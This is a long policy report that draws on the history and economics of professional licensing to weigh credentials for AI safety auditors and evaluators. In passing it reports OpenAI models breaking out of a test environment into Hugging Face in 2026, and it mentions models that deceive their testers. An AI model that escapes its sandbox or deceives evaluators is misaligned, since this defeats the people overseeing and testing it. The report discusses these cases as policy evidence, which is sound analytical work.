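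The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest association of computer scientists, had opposed licensing software engineers from the start. It called licensing "premature" and doubted that a licence would make software better or more reliable, as Hadley (2022) recounts in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*. In statements around 1999 and 2000, the ACM argued that states had designed the engineering licence for civil engineers and that it did not suit the way companies write software. It also feared that a licence would falsely reassure the public and exclude many of the best programmers.

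The examination's rules supported that last objection. Candidates first had to pass a general test of engineering fundamentals, and IEEE-USA acknowledged that many competent software engineers had no preparation for it. A programmer who had spent ten years making medical devices safe might have failed on material she had never needed.

The examination probably ended because hardly anyone needed to pass it, rather than because the ACM opposed it. Texas exempted people who wrote software for their own employer, and few other states were interested in licensing software engineers. An NCEES official told NSPE that it was hard to attract candidates when the boards did not regulate the work. Employers could instead look at a programmer's code or give their own test.

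Only 81 people took the examination in five years. Such low uptake is weak evidence about whether the examination measured competence, and nobody appears to have compared the candidates' later work with that of unlicensed colleagues. A credential can fail for lack of demand even when respected institutions support it, as this one did.

### Cybersecurity's criteria and Britain's chartered titles

Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety than civil engineering is, because attackers deliberately change their methods. The US National Research Council's 2013 report *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* considered whether cybersecurity should become a profession. The council thought the field too broad and too changeable to professionalise as a whole. It advised professionalising a particular occupation within the field only if that occupation had stable, well-defined characteristics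 and its workforce had shortcomings that a credential could remedy.

Even then, it recommended weighing the benefits against three drawbacks. A new requirement may reduce the supply of workers. It may make employers too sure of a candidate who has the certificate, or too dismissive of one who does not. And the standard may be out of date by the time experts agree on it, or may discourage people from learning anything it leaves out.

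AI auditing meets these criteria better than AI safety as a whole does. The new state laws define the auditor's task, and it is reasonably clear what a bad audit would look like. The council's requirement of a known shortcoming is harder to meet because the Illinois audits have not begun, so a regulator who licensed auditors now would have to guess what mistakes they will make.

Britain later took a less restrictive approach to cybersecurity. The UK Cyber Security Council, founded with government support in 2021, awards voluntary professional titles, up to chartered status. Candidates apply within a specialism, such as security testing, so an expert in finding flaws does not have to prove that she could also run a company's risk department. Employers can ask for a title, but people without one may still do the work. If a specialism changes, the council can revise its standard without waiting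 for Parliament.

Chartered status suits a field with many kinds of work, and Britain's plans for AI assurance are similar, with a voluntary code and perhaps a register. But established practitioners still decide who receives chartered status by judging who resembles a good practitioner.

### Five conditions compared

Five differences between the cases seem to have affected the outcome: how stable the knowledge was, how visible failures were, whether there was an identifiable client, whether practitioners worked independently, and how far the state supported the credential.

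| Condition | Medicine | Engineering | Software | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable knowledge | Treatments changed, but the basic sciences gave schools a common core | Mechanics and materials change slowly | Too immature, in the ACM's view | Stable only in some occupations |
| Visible failure | Deaths of individual patients | Explosions and collapses | Frequent faults, seldom traced to one person | Some breaches stay hidden for months |
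| Identifiable client | The patient | A building's owner, or an employer | Usually an employer | Usually an employer |
| Independent practice | Usual | Mainly consultants | Uncommon | Some consultants, many employees |
| State support | Licensing boards that enforced the AMA's grades | Laws in every state, with wide exemptions | Texas led, and few states followed | British support for voluntary titles |

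Medicine shows that an occupation can license people while its methods are changing. Insulin arrived during the reforms, and doctors who had qualified in 1915 had to learn to use it. The reformers could still require chemistry and biology, because those subjects would help doctors understand later treatments. For AI safety the equivalent might be statistics, programming and the design of experiments, which will outlast any particular method of testing a model.

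The comparison fails because doctors by then had good evidence that their basic science mattered. Surgeons who understood infection lost fewer patients. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators who know more statistics are better at finding a model's dangerous abilities. A test of general subjects would also do little to distinguish AI safety workers from other computer scientists, most of whom could pass it without having thought about how a model might deceive its testers.

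A visible failure can quickly produce a law, as it did in Texas, but the law may not address its cause. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the people who had built and tested them worked for one of the most selective employers in the field. They would probably have passed any licensing examination. Isolating the test environment better would have addressed the cause more directly than licensing, much as adding a smell to natural gas did in Texas.

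AI safety also lacks the regular failures that researchers could study in medicine. Law and Kim could compare states because people died of appendicitis in every state every year. A catastrophe caused by AI might happen once or never, and an incompetent evaluator could work for twenty years without anyone finding out. Regulators would have to create the evidence by testing evaluators on systems with planted faults.

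AI safety may differ most from medicine in who buys the work. Law and Kim argue that states regulated doctors, dentists and vets strictly because ordinary people bought their services directly and a mistake could be disastrous. Engineers mostly sold their work to firms that could judge it. By that reasoning, AI safety hardly needs licensing, since its buyers are a few companies full of experts.

But the patient wanted a good doctor and could not recognise one. An AI developer may be able to recognise a good auditor and still prefer a lenient one, because the public bears much of the risk. Giving the developer better information does not solve that problem. Rules about who appoints and pays the auditor might solve it, or a duty to people outside the company might, but neither depends on an examination. Hadley notes a similar gap, which is that AI developers have no equivalent of a patient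 whose interests come first.

Independent practice matters because a professional can refuse only if she can withstand the consequences. A doctor in 1910 who turned away one patient still had the others, but a safety researcher at an AI company has one employer, which also controls the computers and the model she needs for her work. *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?* (Ní Fhaoláin and Hines, 2020) argues that a regulated "AI architect" would be in a stronger position, because the company would need her certificate and she could lose her accreditation for giving it improperly.

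Construction of a public bridge cannot go ahead until a licensed engineer has approved the plans with a seal. A similar seal would give a safety researcher real power only if the law required her approval before a company could release an AI system. An industrial exemption would let the company release it without her approval. Even without an exemption, a company that disliked her answer could look for another licensed researcher. In a field this small, the two might well know each other and the company's reputation for replacing people. That could help her if colleagues refused to take over, or harm her if they needed the job.

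State support is the condition that AI auditing already meets better than software did. No state ever required companies to have their programs approved by someone who had passed the software examination, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor. The AMA's grades also became powerful once the law gave people a reason to care about them. If the agency in California or the attorney general in Illinois began to treat one private certificate as proof of competence, its issuer would gain much of the influence that the AMA had in 1914.

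A state can also withdraw its support. Texas exempted industry's engineers from licensing 28 years after New London because companies asked it to, and AI developers could make the same request once audits begin to cost them money. The small number of auditors is a more immediate problem. If the Illinois law leads to ten or twenty audits a year, an examination for the people who sign them would probably attract fewer than 50 new candidates. NCEES reviewed its software examination, and then abolished it, after candidate numbers were below that level.

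## What licensing does to quality, pay and entry

Economists have studied licensing in occupations as different as midwifery and plumbing, and most find that it raises prices. This may be because the work is better or because fewer people are allowed to do it. To find out which, researchers also have to measure the quality of the work and the number of people doing it.

### Akerlof, Leland and hidden quality

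In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, but services have the same problem. Suppose a town has equal numbers of bad, fair and good building surveyors. A report from a bad surveyor is worth £100 to a house buyer, one from a fair surveyor £300 and one from a good surveyor £500. To stay in the trade, bad surveyors need at least £50 a report, fair ones £220 and good ones £350.

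If buyers could tell good, fair and bad surveyors apart, they would pay each kind enough to stay in work. Since they cannot, they will pay no more than the average value, £300, and the good surveyors leave. The average then falls to £200, so the fair surveyors leave too and only the bad ones remain.

Hayne Leland showed in 1979 that a minimum standard can solve this problem. If the town bars the bad surveyors, the average report is worth £400, which is enough to keep both the fair and the good surveyors working. Two of every three original surveyors now work, and their reports are worth £230 more than the minimum pay they would accept, compared with £50 when only the bad one worked. Leland thought a standard was most likely to help where clients cared a lot about quality and practitioners could improve it cheaply.

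He also warned that a profession may set its own standard too high. Suppose the good surveyors write the examination and make it hard enough that the fair ones fail. Buyers will now pay £500 for a report, so each good surveyor earns £100 more. But the fair surveyors would have worked for £220 and produced reports worth £300. The town loses the difference, and the total gain falls from £230 to £150. The shortage may push the price up further, which would benefit the profession's members at their clients' expense.

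Other economists doubt that licensing has much to do with quality. *The Labor‐Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* contrasts two theories that make different predictions: the public-interest theory, in which a licence tells clients about quality, and capture theory, in which it is a barrier that raises practitioners' wages by keeping others out.

| What the licence does | Price | Number of practitioners | Quality |
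|---|---|---|---|
| Sets a suitable minimum standard | Rises | May fall as bad practitioners leave, or rise as clients' trust attracts good ones | Rises |
| Sets a standard that is too high | Rises further | Falls | Rises for clients who can still afford the service, while others go without |
| Restricts entry without testing skill | Rises | Falls | Stays the same, or falls because practitioners face less competition |

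### American states with different rules

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) compares the same occupation in states where more or fewer of its workers hold a licence, after adjusting for general differences between the states. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants and neighbouring Wisconsin does not. The study uses a national survey that has asked workers about licences since 2015.

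Their estimates imply that fully licensing an unlicensed occupation raises wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but reduces the number of workers by 29%. Workers spend about 0.4 more years in education on average, and licensing delays young people's entry into the occupation by much more than that.

Kleiner and Soltas had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred it from what customers would pay. If licensing added $10 to a bill, customers valued the improvement at about $8. Higher wages made up for only about 60% of what the required training cost workers. Overall, licensing reduced the combined benefit that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12%, and workers bore about 70% of the loss.

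Workers often campaign for licences despite the costs. Kleiner and Soltas point out that new licensing laws may exempt people already in the job, so the costs fall on those who enter later. An experienced AI evaluator could likewise support an examination requirement that exempts her.

The estimates apply to occupations that some states license and others do not, so they are of little use for judging the licensing of doctors, whom every state licenses. Kleiner and Soltas extended the pattern in their data to occupations that every state licenses and projected that a licence would raise customers' willingness to pay by 50%, enough to justify it. For occupations that no state licenses, they projected no increase. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that legislators have not chosen which occupations to license entirely at random.

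The method also assumes that nobody outside the transaction gets hurt. Kleiner and Soltas give the example of construction, where a customer may not pay enough for safety because some of the danger is to people walking past.

### Midwives and deaths in childbirth

In the early twentieth century, puerperal fever, an infection that doctors and midwives could carry to the mother on their hands, caused about half of American deaths in childbirth. States began licensing midwives at different times, so *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) could compare changes in their death rates between 1900 and 1940. For 18 states, it had figures from before and after the law.

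Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War, so if the laws affected only their patients, deaths among those patients fell by roughly 18%. General improvements in hygiene probably don't explain the drop, because deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when the laws came in. Maternal deaths also weren't already falling faster in the states that were about to pass a law.

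Even the least demanding laws reduced deaths by about 5%. Mississippi had no examination and judged midwives on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and readiness to call a doctor in difficult cases. In eight of the 18 states, a midwife could get a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. States that required an examination but not a diploma did no better than these eight. States that required a diploma from a midwifery school seem to have done better, though this could be chance.

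Much of the benefit therefore came from simple lessons about keeping clean, not interfering with a normal birth and recognising when something was wrong. Leland expected a standard to work in these conditions, since patients' lives were at stake and washing one's hands costs almost nothing.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the licensing laws reduced the number of professional midwives. They estimate an increase of 11.6 per 100,000 women of childbearing age, compared with an average of 73.9, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The census missed many of the relatives and neighbours who helped at births, so the total number of people helping may have fallen.

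Doctors had campaigned for these laws, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. They blamed midwives for puerperal fever, although studies at the time found higher death rates among doctors' patients than among those of trained midwives. In Abbott's terms, doctors were trying to take jurisdiction from a rival occupation. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had little political influence. The licences still saved lives, so a self-interested campaign for a credential is a reason to examine it closely but does not show that it is worthless.

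More recent midwifery laws gave mothers a wider choice of who could attend them but did not clearly improve health. Kiser studied American births from 1989 to 2021 and found that home births rose by 20% to 30% when states began to license midwives who were not nurses. The study found little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. Health may not have improved as it had a century earlier because most midwives no longer needed a licensing law to make them learn basic hygiene.

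### Licences on home-repair websites

People can now read customer reviews before hiring a plumber. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) studied a large American website where customers describe a job and tradespeople send quotes. The data covered more than a million requests over at least eight months.

Tradespeople could upload proof of a licence, but customers saw a badge only after the website had checked it, typically about six days later. The researchers could therefore compare how often customers hired the same person just before and just after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, while a first customer review clearly increased hiring. Taken at face value, their estimates imply that the badge helped a tradesperson get hired about as much as cutting a $200 quote to $197.

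They also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently hired someone to work on their homes. Fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their three main reasons for choosing that person. But 53% supported licensing laws and only 16% opposed them, so the low figure doesn't mean that customers thought licences were useless. Some may have ignored licences when choosing because they assumed that the law had already kept bad tradespeople out.

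Farronato and colleagues scored how strict each state's licensing requirements were for 18 occupations. Oregon's requirements for pest controllers, two examinations and $206 in fees, were about average. Rhode Island's requirements for plumbers, five years' experience, two examinations and $737 in fees, were one standard deviation stricter. An increase in strictness of that size was associated with 2.2% fewer quotes and 3.2% higher prices, or about $6 more on a $200 job. Where requirements were stricter, customers were no more likely to give five stars or to use the website again.

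Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023), a blog post about research on another home-services website, quotes the researchers' summary of three earlier papers on digital markets, including the one by Farronato's team. In these papers, licensing raised prices but did not increase customer satisfaction or the measured safety of the service.

Reviews may serve some of the same purpose as a licence. Farronato and colleagues report some evidence, in the version of their study published in 2024, that customers treat the two as substitutes. But a customer can give five stars to an electrician whose wiring will start a fire in ten years. The researchers acknowledge that ratings miss such hidden dangers and harm to other people, and that even their large sample might not reveal very rare but serious mistakes.

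### What a licence signals to an employer

A licence can also help people whom employers would otherwise misjudge. An employer who does not know whether applicants have criminal records may wrongly assume that a Black man is more likely to have one. If the state refuses a licence to anyone convicted of a serious crime, holding that licence shows that he has no such conviction.

*Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2018) combined a national survey of workers with a database of 16,343 legal restrictions on licensing people with criminal records. It found that white men with a licence earned 4% more than comparable white men without one. The difference was 12% for white women, 14% for Black men and 15% for Black women, so pay gaps were smaller among licensed workers.

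In the published version of the study, Blair and Chung (2025) report that Black men gained most from licences that exclude people with criminal records, especially in small businesses and in states that stop employers from asking about convictions on application forms. One would expect this if the licence gave employers information they could not easily get otherwise.

*A Model of Occupational Licensing and Statistical Discrimination* (Blair and Chung, 2020) explains why a licence can be worth more to a group that finds it harder to obtain. An employer learns little from a licence that nearly every applicant can get. But when members of one group have to overcome greater obstacles, those who succeed are likely to be unusually able or determined, so an employer has reason to pay them more.

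These results are about the wages of people who obtained a licence, so they leave out the loss to a Black man who may have no chance of the job because of an old conviction. The 2018 study also compared people at a single point in time, so licence holders may have differed from other workers in ways the survey did not record, though the results held when Blair and Chung controlled for several indirect measures of ability.

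They also compared licences with voluntary certificates. White men gained about as much from either, but for women and Black men, some kinds of licence brought a significantly larger gain than a certificate did. By the same reasoning, a credential in AI safety might help applicants without connections more than well-connected ones, provided they could afford it and employers trusted it.

### Closure and pay, and Redbird's contrary result

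Sociologists have also studied barriers other than licensing. In a 2002 article, Kim Weeden looked at five ways in which American occupations close themselves off: licences, educational requirements, voluntary certificates, professional associations and unions. She argued that these could raise pay by limiting the supply of workers, increasing demand for their services, directing clients towards them or signalling quality. Occupations with more of these barriers generally paid better, even after she allowed for differences in workers' skills.

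*Occupational Closure and Wage Inequality in Germany and the United Kingdom* (Bol and Weeden, 2013) found that closure raised average pay in those countries too. Its measures of closure included apprenticeships and educational credentials as well as licences, so an occupation can gain from closure without a licensing law.

Restricting entry to an occupation may not require a formal credential. *Class origin closure* (2026) uses three decades of British surveys to measure what share of the people in each narrow occupation had parents in the higher professional and managerial class. It describes economic advantages for occupations where this share is high. Studies like this can show that exclusive occupations pay well, but it is harder to show that exclusivity raises pay, because high pay may itself attract people from privileged families.

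By contrast, the sociologist Beth Redbird found no rise in pay when she followed American occupations over about three decades as states began to license them. In *Occupational licensing has no effect on wages* (2017), she also reported that more people, including more women, entered the licensed occupations. She attributes these results to the barriers that exist in unlicensed occupations too. A newcomer may need to know the right people or work out unwritten rules, whereas a licensing law specifies which course to take and which examination to pass.

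Redbird did not recommend licences. She argued that they might discourage experiments, since practitioners must work in the approved way. In Northwestern University's *New examination of occupational licensing contradicts decades of research*, she describes licence requirements as "comprehensive lists of ways to be excluded or removed". She also thought that licensing tended to widen the pay gap between men and women by making it harder for women to move to better-paid work. Blair and Chung found smaller gaps among licence holders. Both could be right if a licence raises a woman's pay at first but makes it harder for her to change jobs later.

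The economists Deyo, Kleiner and Timmons (2018) disputed Redbird's findings in *A Response to “New Closed Shop”*, arguing that earlier studies had found that licensing raised wages and reduced employment. The number of those studies does not settle the matter, because many of them could share a flaw. But later work by Kleiner and Soltas also found higher pay and fewer workers, using a different source of information about who was licensed.

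### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from which workers the researchers compared. A Cato Institute brief on earnings from 1983 to 2019 compares workers in 22 licensed occupations with people of similar education and background in all other occupations. A difference in pay between a licensed pharmacist and an unlicensed chemist could come from the licence, the hours, the responsibility or the demand for medicines. Comparing licensed pharmacists with unlicensed ones would avoid this problem, but every state requires pharmacists to have a licence.

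Following an occupation before and after a law, as Redbird did, is difficult because, as Kleiner and Soltas note, legislators seldom define occupations the way government surveys do. Suppose a new law covers only 30 of every 100 workers in a survey category and raises their pay by 15%. Average pay in the category will rise by just 4.5%, which a researcher could easily miss. This might explain why Redbird found no effect on wages, but it would not by itself explain why she found more people entering.

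Researchers also studied different changes in licensing. Anderson and colleagues studied midwives who had previously needed no licence. Farronato's team left out states that did not regulate an occupation, so their results compare stricter licensing with looser licensing. The first few requirements may remove the most dangerous practitioners, while requiring a fifth year of experience for plumbers adds little except cost. Earlier studies of dentists and nurse practitioners, which also compared stricter and looser rules, mostly found no effect on patients' health.

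Another source of disagreement is how quality is measured, because death rates, star ratings and customers' willingness to pay measure different things. Star ratings would have been nearly useless for choosing a midwife in 1910. Licensed midwives in the South attended about five births a year. At the national rate of about 6.5 maternal deaths per 1,000 births, a midwife would lose a patient about once in 30 years. Her neighbours could not have told from her record whether she was careless, but statisticians could see the effect of licensing across millions of births.

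The effect of licensing probably depends most on how dangerous unlicensed work is. An untrained midwife could kill a healthy woman by failing to wash her hands, while an untrained painter might leave streaks on a wall, so it makes sense for licensing to save lives in one occupation and only raise prices in another. The studies of American medicine discussed earlier fit this pattern, since stricter rules and the closing of weak schools seem to have reduced some deaths.

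### What carries over to AI safety

Unlike the house buyers in the surveying example, AI developers can largely judge an auditor's competence for themselves. A state official, an insurer or a member of the public who reads a summary of the audit cannot judge the auditor. A credential designed for these outsiders would have to show that the auditor is independent as well as skilled.

Harm to outsiders would also prevent researchers from using the developer's willingness to pay as a measure of quality. Suppose a thorough audit costs $2 million more than a superficial one and reduces the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. The extra $2 million prevents $10 million of expected damage. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, the thorough audit saves it just $500,000. The developer will choose the superficial audit, and researchers who judge quality by what clients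 pay would conclude that thoroughness has little value.

Researchers counted failures among midwives, but they could not easily do the same for auditors. If unlicensed auditors missed a serious fault in 2% of audits and licensed auditors in 1%, a researcher would need about 2,300 audits in each group, by a standard statistical calculation, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 20 audits a year across both groups, collecting them would take more than two centuries. The researcher would also have to know which audits had missed a serious fault.

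The studies of pay and entry are somewhat easier to apply to AI safety. The 29% figure comes from occupations such as dental assisting and plumbing, so it is not a precise forecast of how far the number of AI auditors would fall. But a long training requirement would probably delay young entrants in AI safety too. Because the field is so small, losing a few teams could also make auditors less independent. If a licence reduced the number of qualified teams from ten to seven, a developer would have fewer to choose from, and more of those left might already have worked for it.

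Redbird's result makes it more plausible that a fair examination would help people without connections enter AI safety. This would depend on employers dropping some of their informal requirements. If they required both the licence and a reference from someone they knew, outsiders would face two barriers instead of one.

The midwifery laws are the most useful precedent for what a first requirement might contain. Under these laws, midwives learned a few inexpensive practices that prevented a known cause of death. AI evaluators know of some similarly preventable mistakes, such as giving a model too few tools or attempts to show its full ability. A rule could require them to test the model with and without extra tools and attempts and report both scores. A state could make this a condition of every audit without licensing anyone, though a licence would let it bar people who repeatedly ignored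 the rule. Evaluators still have no agreed practice for detecting deceptive models, so a rule could not yet require one.

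## Whether exams, degrees and work samples predict performance

A licence can protect the public only if the exam or degree behind it separates good practitioners from bad ones. Researchers have tested this in several occupations by comparing people's scores or qualifications with their later job performance. In these studies, an exam for American hospital doctors predicted performance fairly well, while a teaching certificate predicted it poorly.

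### Predictive validity and range restriction

Researchers usually express a test's predictive validity as a correlation, which is 0 if scores have no relation to later job performance and 1 if they match it perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in performance that the scores account for, so a test with a validity of 0.40 accounts for 16%. Effort, luck, management and other factors account for the rest.

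An employer can observe the later work only of people it hired, which makes a good test look worse than it is. Psychologists call this range restriction. Suppose the correlation between test scores and job performance would be 0.40 among all applicants, and the employer hires the half with the highest scores. Scores vary much less among those hired than among all applicants, so other things explain more of the differences in their work, and the correlation falls to about 0.25. If the employer hires only the top 5%, it falls to about 0.16.

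Scores on the CodeSignal coding test had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings of MATS fellows, possibly because the fellows' scores covered a narrower range than those of all applicants (range restriction). Applicants admitted despite a poor coding score probably had some other strength, which would weaken the correlation further.

### Hiring methods compared

Psychologists can correct for range restriction if they know how widely the original applicants' scores varied. For years many of them relied on a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave corrected figures for many hiring methods and treated tests of general mental ability as the central method. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argued that many of the corrections were much too large.

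In about 80% of the underlying studies, researchers gave the test to people who already worked for the employer. These employees had got their jobs some other way, perhaps through an interview, so their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores would have. Reviewers had nevertheless adjusted the results as if the employer had used the test to hire them. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues recall that one of the journal's referees asked why they had not published this 40 years earlier.

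| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Level that about 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Background questionnaire, scored on past employees' results | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 (0.23 in 21st-century studies) | 0.13 |
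| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers mark the answers on a set scale. In a work sample test, the candidate does part of the job. Methods designed for a particular job predicted performance best, which favours an exam on evaluating AI models over a general test of reasoning.

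Relevant experience before hiring barely predicted performance. That counts against laws, certificates and job notices that require a set number of years of experience, though the average could hide a real benefit from the first few months.

Sackett and colleagues gave no revised figure for degrees because the older source reported too little about level of education for them to check it. They also set aside the older source's figure of 0.44 for job tryouts, which resemble the work trials that some AI safety employers want. That figure came from a 1972 report on the petroleum industry, and they could find no account of its methods. The best support here for work trials is therefore the figure of 0.33 for work samples, which is useful but lower than the figure for a good interview.

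The validity of structured interviews ranged from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, so an employer cannot count on getting the average result. Some employers write better questions than others, and the method may suit some jobs better.

Other psychologists think the revision went too far. If a study has range restriction, leaving out the correction understates how well the method predicts performance. Mental ability may also matter more in complex jobs than in the average job. Sackett and colleagues accept that the restriction can be large if the employer hired at most a tenth of applicants using a method very similar to the one being studied. Some AI safety programmes are that selective, so the revised figures may be too low for them.

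The choice of method also affects who is hired. Black candidates scored on average 0.79 standard deviations below White candidates on mental ability tests, compared with 0.23 below in structured interviews. A combination of six methods predicted performance with a validity of 0.61, and leaving out the mental ability test lowered this only to 0.56. An employer could therefore drop the test with the widest gap and still predict performance almost as well. Work samples had a gap of 0.67, so hands-on tests are not automatically fairer.

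MATS applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. That is equivalent to a correlation of 0.28 to 0.58, about what one would expect from a reasonable mix of hiring methods. But mentors who helped choose a fellow may be inclined to rate that fellow well, and a rating after a few months is an early measure of a research career.

### Doctors' exam scores and their patients

Doctors who finish hospital training in internal medicine in the United States can take the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) linked the scores of 6,898 new hospital doctors to what happened to their patients over 455,120 hospital stays. Half the patients were 79 or older. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital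 and adjusted for patients' characteristics, so that a doctor would not look better just because her hospital admitted healthier people.

Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died in that time, the difference is roughly three deaths per 1,000 stays. The top scorers' patients were also 9% less likely to be readmitted within seven days. Within 30 days, they were 3.5% less likely to die, and there was no clear difference in readmissions.

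Supervisors had also rated each doctor at the end of training, after seeing her work. Their ratings predicted none of these outcomes. Patients of highly rated doctors died slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. This is troubling for AI safety, where employers often trust a colleague's recommendation more than a test.

Supervisors' ratings can still help predict other outcomes. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* found that doctors with higher ratings for professionalism and communication got better patient reviews in their first year of working alone. Exam scores also predict some outcomes but not others. *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance*, a review of studies on medical licensing exams, found that scores in family medicine predicted later exam results but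 not supervisors' ratings. Among trainee cancer and blood specialists, scores did not predict publications. A regulator therefore has to decide which outcome matters before asking whether a credential predicts it.

Gray works for ABIM, which has an interest in showing that its exam matters. The study also compares high and low scorers rather than certified and uncertified doctors, so it does not show that the pass mark is in the right place. High scorers may also just be more conscientious. If so, a hospital could still use scores to choose good doctors, but making doctors study harder for the exam might not save lives. However, everyone in the study had already completed medical school and hospital training, so range restriction may have hidden some of the exam's value.

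Doctors' later test scores seem to predict performance too. ABIM also runs a continuing knowledge test, the LKA, for certified doctors, and its *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,000 of them. Almanac, a publication on doctors' continuing education, reports 4.1 fewer deaths per 1,000 hospital stays for the top quarter of scorers than for the bottom quarter. This supports testing people again during their careers. The certificates now sold in AI governance and auditing generally use credit for taking courses instead.

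### Certified and uncertified teachers

An ordinary American teaching certificate traditionally required a year or two of full-time study in an approved programme. Around 2000, New York City could not find enough teachers with one. Over six school years it hired more than 50,000 teachers, of whom 34% had no certificate and 20% came through alternative routes. The largest of these routes was the Teaching Fellows programme, whose recruits trained for seven weeks in the summer before they started teaching.

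Kane, Rockoff and Staiger (2008), in *What does certification tell us about teacher effectiveness?*, compared the maths and reading scores of pupils whose teachers had different certification. They adjusted for each pupil's scores and absences the year before, family poverty, and the make-up of the class and school. Pupils of uncertified teachers did as well in maths as pupils of certified ones. The largest difference between certified teachers and any other group was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st.

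Individual teachers differed far more. Among elementary school maths teachers, the gap between the best quarter and the worst quarter was 0.33 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. A teacher's results in her first two years predicted her later results better than her certificate did.

These results suggest that the certificate added little to the screening that employers already did, not that anyone can teach. The city had chosen all these teachers, and fewer than 15% of applicants to the Teaching Fellows programme became fellows, after a selection process that included a trial lesson, an essay and an interview. Test scores are also a narrow measure of teaching, and uncertified teachers tended to work in schools with poorer pupils, a difference the researchers could adjust for only as far as their data allowed.

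Kane and colleagues concluded that schools would gain more by keeping their most effective teachers than by changing the mix of certificates among new ones. That approach is harder to apply to AI auditors because their mistakes may never be discovered, while a school sees a teacher's results within a year.

### Adding a degree requirement to an exam

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply to become AI evaluators and 200 of them are competent. If an exam passes 80% of the competent applicants and 30% of the rest, 160 competent people and 240 others pass. Competent people then make up 40% of those who pass, compared with 20% of all applicants.

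Only 40% of the people who passed the exam are competent. The regulator thinks this is too low, so it also requires a relevant degree. Half of the competent people who passed have one, as do 40% of the others who passed, which leaves 80 competent people and 96 others. The competent share rises to 45%, but the two requirements together exclude 120 of the original 200 competent applicants, 80 of them because of the degree rule.

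| Requirement | Competent people left | Others left | Share competent | Competent people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam only | 160 | 240 | 40% | 40 |
| Exam, plus a degree held by 50% of competent passers and 40% of the others | 80 | 96 | 45% | 120 |
| Exam, plus a degree held by 80% of competent passers and 20% of the others | 128 | 48 | 73% | 72 |
| Exam, plus a work test passed by 80% of competent passers and 30% of the others | 128 | 72 | 64% | 72 |

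The result depends mostly on how well the degree separates competent people from the others who passed the exam. If 80% of the competent people and 20% of the others had a degree, 176 people would still be left, but nearly three-quarters of them would be competent. A degree can be a good guide to ability among all applicants but add little after an exam if both reflect the same knowledge. A test of something the exam leaves out, such as hands-on work with a model, is more likely to add information.

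The results also depend on how many applicants are competent. If 600 of the 1,000 were competent, 80% of those who passed the exam would be competent. Adding the degree rule would raise this to just 83% and exclude another 240 competent applicants.

The exam in the example is also better than most real ones. Suppose it had a validity of 0.40, like the average job knowledge test, and "competent" meant the best fifth of applicants. If 400 people passed and both scores and ability followed a bell curve, about 125 of the 200 competent applicants would pass, and they would make up about 31% of those who passed.

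Requiring a degree as well as the exam would help an individual employer slightly but could leave a country short of evaluators. An employer that picks 20 people at random from those who qualify would get eight competent evaluators with the exam alone and nine with both requirements. It would never notice the people it turned away. A government that needs 150 competent evaluators could find them with the exam alone, but the degree rule would leave only 80 in the whole country.

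### How AI weakens exams and papers as evidence

The studies of doctors and teachers date from a time when candidates mostly did their own work. In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026), Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, argues that competent-looking work is ceasing to be a reliable sign of a competent person, because AI has reduced the effort of producing plausible work more quickly than the effort of checking it. The article is an opinion essay and offers no data, but the invented exam shows how large the effect could be. If secret help from AI raised the pass rate to 95% for competent applicants and 70% for the others, 750 people would pass and only 25% of them would be competent, compared with 20% of all applicants.

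Take-home tests are the most exposed to candidates using AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute uses one for its biological post. A supervised exam can keep AI out, but then it measures how people work without tools they would use every day in the job. Cawley (2026) reported in *Anthropic hiring manager says he stopped giving coding interviews* that the manager stopped because Claude, the company's AI, is better at them. Examiners could instead give every candidate the same AI tools and a task in which those tools make known mistakes. The score would then depend on whether the candidate noticed the mistakes, which is close to what an evaluator does at work.

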